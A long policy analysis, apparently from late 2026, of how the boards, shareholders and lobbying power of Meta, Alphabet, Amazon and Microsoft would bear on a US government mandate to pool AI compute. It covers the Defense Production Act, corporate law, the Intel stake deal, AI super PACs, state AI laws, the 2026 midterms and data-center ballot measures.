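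Directors have the least choice when they are asked to merge the lab "voluntarily." If the president asked Alphabet to put Google DeepMind into a national project without ordering it to, Alphabet's board would have to justify the merger as good for Alphabet. The board could argue that cooperating would avoid a harsher demand later. Kalash makes a similar case for small public stakes, which he calls "political insurance" because they may cost a company less than punitive regulation or an antitrust suit. It is easier to justify a 5 percent stake this way than the loss of an entire frontier lab.

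Antitrust law would also be a problem, since a merger of the leading labs would combine close competitors. Section 708 of the DPA lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and it can shield them from antitrust claims, but only if they follow its procedure. The rest of the act gives no such immunity. A board that relied on an official's assurances and skipped the procedure would risk antitrust claims, and its lawyers would probably have warned it of this.

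The most serious conflict of interest would arise if an executive gained personally from the merger, for example by getting a committee seat like those in *AI 2027*. If the executive were a founder who controls the company, the seat could be a benefit that other shareholders don't get. Since Delaware changed its rules in March 2025, a controlling shareholder is someone with a majority of the votes, or with at least a third of them and managerial power. A deal that benefits a controller is now protected if either an independent committee or a vote of the disinterested shareholders properly approves it. Before the change, most such deals needed both to get the full protection of the business judgment rule. A founder could therefore take the seat with much less legal risk than in 2024, provided that a committee of independent directors examined the terms.

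Directors would run more legal risk by granting an informal government request than by obeying a formal order, so a board that wanted to cooperate would probably ask the government to issue an order.

### How far section 707 protects a board

A company would want an order because section 707 of the DPA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, protects any person from damages or penalties for conduct that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress must keep renewing most of the act, but section 707 does not expire, so a company would keep its protection for past compliance if the rest of the act lapsed. A company would find it harder to claim that protection for an order issued during a lapse.

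The section most obviously affects customers. If Microsoft delayed a bank's computing work to fill a priority order, the bank could not collect damages for the delay. *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976) concerned airliners that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War. The federal appeals court accepted the DPA as a defense even though officials had often made informal requests instead of issuing formal orders. That decision would help a company that delivered late because of an informal request, but it is much weaker support for a board that gave away a laboratory in response to one.

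The wording is broad enough to cover some shareholder suits, because directors are persons and most derivative suits ask for damages, but no well-known decision settles the question. Even if courts read it generously, shareholders could still ask a court to block or cancel a transaction, because an injunction is neither damages nor a penalty. The protection also covers only what results from compliance. If an order demanded chips and the board also offered its research staff, or gave up the right to sue over the price, a shareholder could argue that the order didn't cause that decision.

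Section 707 forbids companies to charge more for priority orders than for comparable ones, so shareholders could not blame a board for failing to demand a premium. But the section gives the company a legal defense without a right to reimbursement. The Supreme Court made that distinction in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange sought reimbursement from the government for their settlement with veterans.

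### Who holds the votes

Shareholders can punish a board only if they have the votes. The figures below are rounded and come from the companies' 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before an annual meeting.

| Company | State | Largest holder of votes | Who could replace the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61 percent | Zuckerberg alone |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52 percent together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
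| Amazon | Delaware | Jeff Bezos, about 9 percent | A coalition of large investors |
| Microsoft | Washington | Vanguard, about 9 percent | A coalition of large investors |

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares that give their founders ten votes per share. Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of Meta but holds more than four times that share of the votes, which is a majority. Other investors could not outvote him or remove him, whether he fought a mandate they would accept or accepted one they opposed. They could sue, and as a controlling shareholder he would personally owe them duties.

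Concentrated control can help a company hold out for years, because no investor can threaten the chief executive's job. But it also gives the government one person to persuade or frighten. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet day to day, and neither has a voting majority alone, so an official would need to win over both of them or the managers they trust. Bezos has too few votes to count as a controller under Delaware's new definition, but he owns Blue Origin, a rocket company with large federal contracts. If Amazon gave way quickly, shareholders would ask whether those contracts had influenced him.

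Public ownership would threaten founders' voting control, which an order for chips would not. Suppose Sanders's tax applied to Meta and gave the government one new share, with one vote, for every existing share. Zuckerberg's portion of the votes would fall from 61 percent to about 42 percent, and the government would hold about 31 percent. The same calculation for Alphabet would reduce Page and Brin's portion from 52 percent to a little under 30. Both companies would probably fight this demand harder than any other on the scale, whatever the compensation.

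Microsoft has no such founder. Its directors and executives own well under 1 percent of the shares, and its largest shareholders are Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest on behalf of millions of savers. The directors depend on these funds' votes for re-election every year, so if shareholder opinion moves any of the four boards, it will most likely be Microsoft's.

Some states are also making shareholder suits harder. Delaware's 2025 amendments limited most requests for company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes evidence of a hidden bargain harder to find. Texas now lets listed companies require a shareholder to own up to 3 percent of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, which is $30 billion at a trillion-dollar company. In January 2025, news outlets reported talks at Meta about moving its incorporation to Texas.

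### What Intel's board did in August 2025

Intel's board had to make a similar decision, though about its shares, not its compute. The company lost about $19 billion in 2024 and was counting on grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later and kept his job.

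On August 18 David Shapiro, a Commerce Department official, called Intel's finance chief and offered to release grants the department had withheld in exchange for the government getting about a tenth of the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a column on papers from a later lawsuit, Shapiro told Intel not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences. Trump planned to announce the deal four days later.

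Intel's directors thought the government's offer unattractive, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which relays reporting by WIRED. On August 20 they wanted to renegotiate, but they approved the deal on August 22, and Intel (2025) announced the agreement with the Commerce Department the same day. The approval came fifteen days after the president attacked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and the company had not gone to court.

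The fullest account of the Intel deal's terms is in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an individual shareholder's suit opposing the deal. According to the complaint, Intel gave the government 433 million shares, worth about $11 billion at the time, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded. The government also received a warrant to buy a further 4.9 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business within five years. The Los Angeles Times reports that the August 20 offer included a warrant for 9.9 percent. If both figures are right, the board got the warrant halved in two days, which would support Intel's lawyers' claim that there was some negotiation.

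Paisner argues that Intel got nothing for its shares, because the government was only paying money it owed. The complaint's figures make this doubtful. Of the $5.7 billion outstanding under Intel's main grant, the company had billed only $850 million by late June 2025. To get most of the rest, it had to reach construction milestones, and in July it announced that it was slowing its Ohio project. In exchange for the shares, Intel got immediate cash and was released from those obligations as far as the law allowed, though it may have paid too much.

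Intel's board also benefited, because the Commerce Department promised to vote its shares, with limited exceptions, for the directors' nominees and proposals. Paisner calls this a personal gain for the directors, and Semafor's *Intel sovereign wealth stake is bad news for shareholders* points out that it weakens activist investors, who need other shareholders' votes to force changes. Zuckerberg would not need such a promise. It would help the boards of Amazon and Microsoft more, since a friendly block of 10 percent could decide a close vote there. A court would have reason to be suspicious if either board accepted it.

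Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find the deal unauthorized and void. It said the stake could also hurt sales abroad, where it earned 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, and expose it to other countries' rules on subsidized companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt company's*. Intel also warned that other government bodies might try to turn their grants into shares, according to *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants*, a Reuters report carried by the Ghanaian Times. Cloud companies would face a similar risk to foreign sales, since a European bank might not want its data with a company whose chips Washington could claim.

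Paisner sued in March 2026, alleging disloyalty, lack of care and waste, and asked the court to cancel the shares. According to the Los Angeles Times, the board's minutes show no sign that the directors took legal advice on whether the government could demand stock. Their law firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work in a deal with the administration, and the complaint treats this as a conflict of interest. Intel and the Commerce Department say the share deal was legal, and the department relies on a clause that lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* questions whether either the CHIPS Act or the DPA allows the government to become a shareholder in this way.

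The disloyalty claim is the most interesting one for the four companies. Paisner argues that directors who had watched the president attack Tan would have feared for their own reputations, and so could not judge the offer independently. If a court accepted that, almost any board that gave in to a public threat would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts usually want evidence of a more definite personal interest, so the claim may well fail. In *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026), the legal blog The D&O Diary predicts that both sides will use familiar arguments, with shareholders accusing directors of protecting their relations with a regulator and directors answering that cooperation secured money the company needed.

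Section 707 would not help Intel's directors, because the government never issued a DPA order.

The four companies would be in a much stronger position than Intel was. None needs $9 billion from Washington to finish its factories, and a board with Alphabet's profits could refuse for a long time. But Intel's directors disliked the offer and still gave way within four days, and the deal shaped later decisions. In August 2026, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026), Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale.

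Nvidia, a richer company, gave way to government pressure in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over affairs with a subordinate and with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board at first refused to take him back. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* reported that the board reinstated him 11 days after he left, following what the board called "input from senior levels of the United States government". This is only limited evidence that a president can overrule a board, because he was pushing for something shareholders liked. Many employees and investors also wanted Huang back, and the shares rose sharply on the news.

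### Whether shareholders would force a fight

The best argument that boards, founders and shareholders would allow a lawsuit against the government is its low cost. A suit might cost a company tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of what each of the four spends on data centers. Even a small chance of keeping the chips, or of getting a fair price for them, would be worth far more than the legal fees. Large investors can make this calculation and vote against directors who failed to. Executives are paid largely in shares, so they would lose money if the share price fell.

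Investors might also react before the government had taken anything. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, expects markets to price in political risk once they see that the state can commandeer a lab's assets. Lower valuations would make it harder for the lab to raise money and pay for compute it had already ordered. The four companies are less exposed to this than independent labs, though Alphabet's shareholders would still lose money if the market began to expect the government to take its data centers.

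Much of this argument holds for a demand without fair payment, but it leaves out government retaliation, which can easily cost a company more than a lawsuit. All four companies need permits, federal contracts and the goodwill of antitrust officials, and a board could reasonably decide that suing over a tenth of its chips was not worth putting those at risk. The business judgment rule would protect that decision.

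Large investors may also object less to a mandate than the value of the chips suggests. Vanguard and BlackRock own shares in all four companies and in Nvidia. If the government moved compute from Amazon to a project that Microsoft hosts, an index fund would lose on one holding and gain on another. The fund would object to confiscation, which takes value from the companies as a group, but it would have much less reason to object to a paid transfer between them.

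Shareholder suits are also slow. Paisner asked for Intel's records in November 2025 and sued in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). By the time he sued, the government had owned its stake for more than six months. By early December 2026 the shares had roughly tripled, from the $20.47 the government paid to $62.54, despite falling by more than half from their June peak. The rise does not prove that the board acted properly, but few investors campaign against directors after a gain that large.

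A national project could use seized chips within weeks, so a court judgment two years later might bring shareholders some money but would come too late to stop the project. Investors would have the most influence in the first days, through private calls to directors and a falling share price. They would probably press the board to demand proper payment and go to court for it, and would be likely to oppose compliance itself only if the order offered little or no payment. At Meta, Zuckerberg would decide how much even this pressure mattered.

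## Measuring lobbying and campaign strength by results

The four companies' record in recent political fights is better evidence of their strength than their budgets, as long as those fights resemble one over compute. The companies run some of the largest lobbying operations in Washington, and since 2025 AI investors have built political committees with more than $100 million behind them. But in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues through Washington and found little connection between a side's money and its success. The defenders of existing policy had the advantage, because most proposals for change fail.

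### What the companies report spending

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Lobbyists | Reported so far for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | 86 in spring 2026 | About $19 million, January to September |
| Amazon | $17.7 million | 33 on staff and 6 outside firms in 2025 | $4.4 million, January to March |
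| Alphabet | $16.6 million | 111 in spring 2026 | $9.4 million, January to June |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | 13 on staff and 19 outside firms in 2025 | About $5.6 million, January to June |

The 2025 totals for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Amazon published its own figure in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025). The last column adds up quarterly filings, most of which appear in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Amazon's first-quarter figure comes from Quiver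 Quantitative (2026).

The lobbyist counts are not comparable across the table because Issue One includes people at outside firms, while Legis1, a service that compiles the filings, lists staff and firms separately. Legis1 counted 13 in-house lobbyists for Meta in 2025 and 22 outside firms that it hired.

Estimates of spending differ too. Legis1 puts Meta at $30.0 million for 2025 and Microsoft at $12.9 million. A Bloomberg count reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts Alphabet at $13.1 million, about $3.5 million below Issue One's figure. Companies amend their filings, and trackers treat subsidiaries and outside firms differently. Companies may also choose between two legal definitions of lobbying. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) found that Nvidia used the tax code's definition for the third quarter, while OpenAI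 and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. In all the tallies, Meta spends the most of the four and Microsoft the least.

Only part of this money concerns AI. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Meta's filings for late 2025 also covered children's online safety. Amazon's filings for early 2026 also covered drones and job training. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists together earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest clients.

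Together the four companies spent about $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. They plan to spend around ten thousand times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026, so they could increase their lobbying budgets many times over if a mandate threatened their data centers. Their current lobbying spending is therefore weak evidence of how much they would spend to fight one.

### What the filings leave out

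Federal reports do not cover state lobbying, on which Amazon spent another $9.7 million in 2025. They also leave out most of what a company gives to groups that argue on its behalf. Amazon's statement lists several hundred trade associations, think tanks and other nonprofits that each received at least $10,000 from its public policy office that year, but it does not give the amounts. One is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which by Legis1's count spent $71.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about as much as the four companies combined. Others include the Data Center Coalition, NetChoice and TechNet, which lobby for technology companies.

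The list also includes the R Street Institute and the Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine. Both published arguments against government control of AI in 2026. The payments are relevant to readers comparing the two sides, but they do not show that Amazon shaped the arguments, since both groups favored free markets long before the AI debate. Amazon also paid the Council on Foreign Relations, as well as the Brookings Institution and the Center for American Progress, which lean toward a larger role for government. Companies that give this widely can probably count on some friendly articles and wide access, whatever the issue.

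Advertising is harder to trace. The largest pro-industry committee, Leading the Future, has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can pay for issue ads without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

Lobbying totals also exclude gifts to the president's own projects. In October 2025 the White House listed all four companies as donors to its new ballroom. A month earlier, Alphabet's YouTube had agreed to pay $24.5 million, including $22 million for the ballroom, to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. Meta had settled a similar suit in January 2025 for $25 million, most of it for his presidential library.

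The companies also have access that doesn't appear in any filing. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg to his AI advisory council in 2026, and Issue One says the White House stepped in that summer to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Trump can also withdraw such favors, so they may make the companies more reluctant to oppose him openly.

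### Who paid for the AI committees

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs that favors light federal regulation of AI and opposes separate state rules. Its biggest named donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are not among them.

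The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, HR NEWS reports, though its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. The network later claimed $140 million in commitments. By the election it had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's syndicated news report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million.

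Amazon's statement describes a conventional political action committee, funded by voluntary gifts from employees and shareholders. Meta is the only one of the four companies with its own super PACs. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into an effort to elect friendly state politicians, starting in Texas and Illinois. Candidates for state office do not file with the Federal Election Commission, so its totals miss much of this money. *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (Dulani, 2026) describes a broader move of AI and crypto money into the states. A friendly state legislature can stop a state AI law but has no power over a federal compute mandate, so this spending would do little to help Meta resist one.

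Leading the Future won most of its races, but mostly by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Of the 48 candidates for Congress it backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First won 10 of 17. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending through federal records and, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Candidates in contested races did badly. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North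 Carolina, each received more than $500,000 from the network and also lost.

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in a June primary in New York. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. (Amazon had given him $250 in 2025, in one of its routine contributions to state legislators.) The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced that he would not give again.

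Helping a candidate win does not always secure their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

### The fight over state AI laws

The industry's main legislative aim since 2025 has been to stop states from making their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for all four companies were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Many state attorneys general, several Republican governors and senators such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, objected to it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

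Republican leaders tried again in November, with Trump's support, this time through the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December, and the final bill contained neither the ban nor the GAIN AI Act. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered burdensome could also lose some of their federal broadband money.

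Issue One counts the president's order among the industry's biggest wins, but overstates its effect by calling it a moratorium that blocks state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so each one stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Still, the industry got at least part of a ban from the president within days of failing for the second time to get one from Congress.

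States kept legislating, and the companies have a mixed record of resisting state laws. In 2024 Google and Meta helped persuade California's governor to veto a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. A milder California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. New York's law was also weakened. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 capped them at $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while asking for a federal standard. Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 and then, after complaints from businesses, postponed its start from February to June 2026.

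The companies got a weaker or later law in each of these states, but they did not prevent one. The industry has done better in Washington, where it has benefited from inaction. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times in July that the companies had resoundingly lost the fight over state laws but had still had a good quarter because very little had changed in federal regulation. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος relays the interview in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Kak also said the lobbyists wanted government support for the industry as much as they wanted to prevent regulation.

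### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, taking seats in states that Republicans had thought safe. Many of their candidates campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 percent to 45.1 in the Associated Press's count, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, unseated the governor of Texas. Elon Musk, who owns one of the frontier labs, had spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026).

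Data centers do not explain the whole result. The party that holds the White House usually loses seats in midterm elections, and many voters were angry with Trump for other reasons.

The local ballot measures give cleaner evidence because voters were deciding a question about data centers. Counts vary, but most reports give 41 local measures in ten states, a figure that Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes from CNBC. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a legal analysis written after the count had finished, found that voters favored new limits in 40 of the 41. Rosebud Consulting counted 44 restrictions approved, and Ballotpedia, which covered all of 2026, found that 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. In every count, the only exception is Harwood,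 North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Some coverage exaggerated what the measures did. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that voters everywhere else banned data centers or halted every planned one. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), at least six places voted for an outright ban with a halt to planned projects. National Law Review describes many of the rest as targeted limits, such as a 180-day pause or, most often, a 25-megawatt cap on a site's power demand. Even a 25-megawatt cap would keep hyperscalers from building the largest AI data centers, which need hundreds of megawatts or more. The 7.4-gigawatt national cluster that Epoch AI studied would use about 300 times the cap.

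Mother Jones also reports a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high number, and nobody seems to have checked it. Even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the industry and its allies spent far more and still lost 40 times out of 41.

The national polls match the local votes. A post-election survey of 39,938 people by the research firm SSRS for the Associated Press and other news organizations found 76 percent opposed to a new data center in their community, according to *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. Heatmap, a climate news site, found 75 percent opposed in August. The share depends on the question. Pew found six in ten adults uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, and an October poll of Ohio by Ohio Northern University found 55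 percent opposed.

How much people care is less clear. In the SSRS survey, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But HR NEWS, summarizing pre-election polls, noted that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true because people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name, then put the cost of living first when they have to choose. A politician who sides with the companies probably risks a few percentage points of the vote, which matters in a close race but hardly at all in a safe seat.

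### Why attention weakens business

| Contest | Who decided | Result for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senators, in a recorded vote | Lost 99 to 1 |
| The same idea in the defense bill, December 2025 | Congressional leaders | Lost |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The president | Won, with limited legal effect |
| New York's AI safety law | Governor and legislature, in negotiation | Lost, but with weaker terms |
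| Bores's congressional primary, June 2026 | Primary voters | Won |
| Contested general-election races, November 2026 | Voters | Mostly lost |
| Local limits on data centers, November 2026 | Voters | Lost 40 of 41 |
| A binding federal AI law | Congress, by not acting | Won so far |

The industry did best where few people were deciding or watching. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers a possible explanation. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, a subject most voters ignore, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers in each country largely got the rules they wanted under governments of different parties. Culpepper argues that money mattered less than managers' other advantages: politicians relied on them for expertise, journalists repeated what they said, and they belonged to the informal working groups where much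 of the decision-making took place.

These advantages shrink when voters start to follow an issue. A politician who can win votes by opposing the companies has a reason to learn the subject and find other experts. In Culpepper's comparison, managers had much more trouble getting their way on executive pay, which angered voters, than on takeovers.

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied issues on which American companies took a common position, using the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as his guide. These issues tend to be prominent and ideological, and business usually won only when public opinion was already moving its way. If the four companies and the Chamber all campaigned against a mandate, that would be a sign that the issue had become one on which voters matter most.

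A compute pooling mandate would get heavy press coverage from the start, so Culpepper's argument predicts that the companies would have less influence than usual over whether it happened but more over its details. Officials would have to decide which chips count as available, how to calculate a fair price, which customers to exempt and how quickly a data center must meet security standards. Few voters would follow these decisions, and the companies' engineers know far more about the issues than the officials do. The companies would probably lose the public argument but win many of the exemptions.

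This prediction could be wrong for two reasons. Culpepper studied conflicts between business and voters, but a mandate would set business against a president, and voters might dislike both. The managers he studied also had years to shape the rules, whereas a frightened government might allow only days.

Infobae reports that OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying filing already mentions antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Labs that joined a common project would need broader protection.

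### Blocking a bill and undoing an order

American lawmaking favors opponents of new laws. A bill must pass both chambers and either get the president's signature or survive his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes. If a mandate needed a new law, the four companies would have a good chance of stopping it even in a Congress that disliked them.

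Sanders's stock tax is a partial exception because the Senate can pass some tax measures with a simple majority, but the tax would still need a president willing to sign it.

Once a president has signed an order, Congress could cancel it only by passing a law, which he would veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override, well short of two-thirds. The companies would need more support than that, at a time when siding with them is unpopular.

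Four political routes would stay open after an order:

- **Persuading the president.** He can change or withdraw an order alone. This is where gifts, advisory seats and personal calls count most.
- **Money.** An order that pays market prices for compute would soon need more than the DPA's standing fund holds. Congress can refuse the money by doing nothing, so here the companies would again be defending inaction.
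- **Renewal of the DPA.** Allies of the companies in Congress could let the act lapse or insist on limits for data centers before voting to renew it.
- **Oversight.** From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees and can demand documents and testimony. They are likely to ask the companies as many hard questions as the administration.

Denying funding would work best against the mildest mandates, which pay the companies properly. It would do little against an order that pays only token sums, where the companies have the most to lose and would have to rely on the courts.

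The companies' best political chance therefore comes before an order is signed. But the administration has lately dealt with AI companies one at a time, often without warning. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model, in a half-year when Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst quoted in the Greek report, compared the government's policy to letters addressed to a single company. Companies would have little time to form an alliance against an action of that kind.

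### Whose side the voters would take

Most Americans dislike what the companies are building, which seems to make a mandate easier to impose. A senator would gain little by defending Amazon's right to its chips, and a president could present the order as making rich companies serve the country. Politicians also have recent evidence that the industry cannot punish them. After the election, Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than pro-AI spending, according to the report NDTV Profit carried.

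But the same voters have little reason to trust a federal AI project. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly as many doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. In NBC's exit poll on Election Day 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The government would be asking people who would rather have less AI to support a project meant to build more powerful AI sooner. Many of them also voted against Trump's party, and would probably suspect that he wanted the computers for himself.

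In November, voters rejected new construction near their homes, with its effects on electricity bills, water and noise. An order taking over existing data centers would avoid most of these complaints because it would build nothing new, while a government cluster would face them directly. Limits on new building could therefore push a president toward taking existing compute, and could also raise its price. National Law Review reports early signs that finished data centers are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build, and the companies would ask for that higher value in compensation.

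Public anger may affect how much the government pays companies under a mandate more than whether the mandate is imposed. HR NEWS reported that House progressives introduced a resolution on October 29 opposing any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. A president who paid Microsoft billions of dollars a year for its chips would be accused of bailing it out, even if he had ordered it to hand them over. He would therefore have a political reason to pay less, and the companies would then resist harder.

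Public support would probably also depend on the mandate's stated purpose. Issue One says that roughly 80 percent of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow development. These voters would be more likely to back pooled compute as a way to slow the race and test models properly than as a way to beat China. Trump has been making the second argument. He told reporters on November 20 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI, superintelligence. If he issued an order on those grounds in 2027, the most likely public reaction would be hostility to both him and the companies. Neither side could count on voters for support, including when the order ran into trouble in court or in Congress.

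## Predicting the court fight over a mandate

A company could go to federal court the same day it received a mandate. It would ask for an immediate suspension of the order, because a full case would take too long to stop the project. The companies would probably lose a challenge to a paid priority order but win one against a forced merger of labs. Challenges to large allocations and forced sales are harder to predict. No court has ruled on such an order, so these predictions rest on the statute and older cases.

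### Whether the powers are in force

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for a few months at a time. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists one earlier lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991. After the 2025 lapse, Congress extended the act to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of an August draft of a stopgap spending bill, would extend it to December 11. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law in early September. It funds the government until December 11, so the temporary powers are almost certainly still in force in early December 2026, days before they expire.

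Congress will probably extend them again. The White House budget office has asked for another stopgap until March 31, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that lawmakers might attach the annual defense bill to it. Congress used a stopgap or the defense bill for each of the last three renewals.

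A lapse of the Defense Production Act would only partly protect the companies. The law firm Haynes Boone wrote that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not sign new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, but could arguably still place priority orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared an open-ended Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. If that contract has a rating, agencies could arguably use it during a lapse to place priority orders with three of the four companies, but not with Meta, which isn't on the contract.

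Four parts of the act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They cover price controls, legal protection for companies that comply, voluntary agreements among companies, and reviews of foreign investment.

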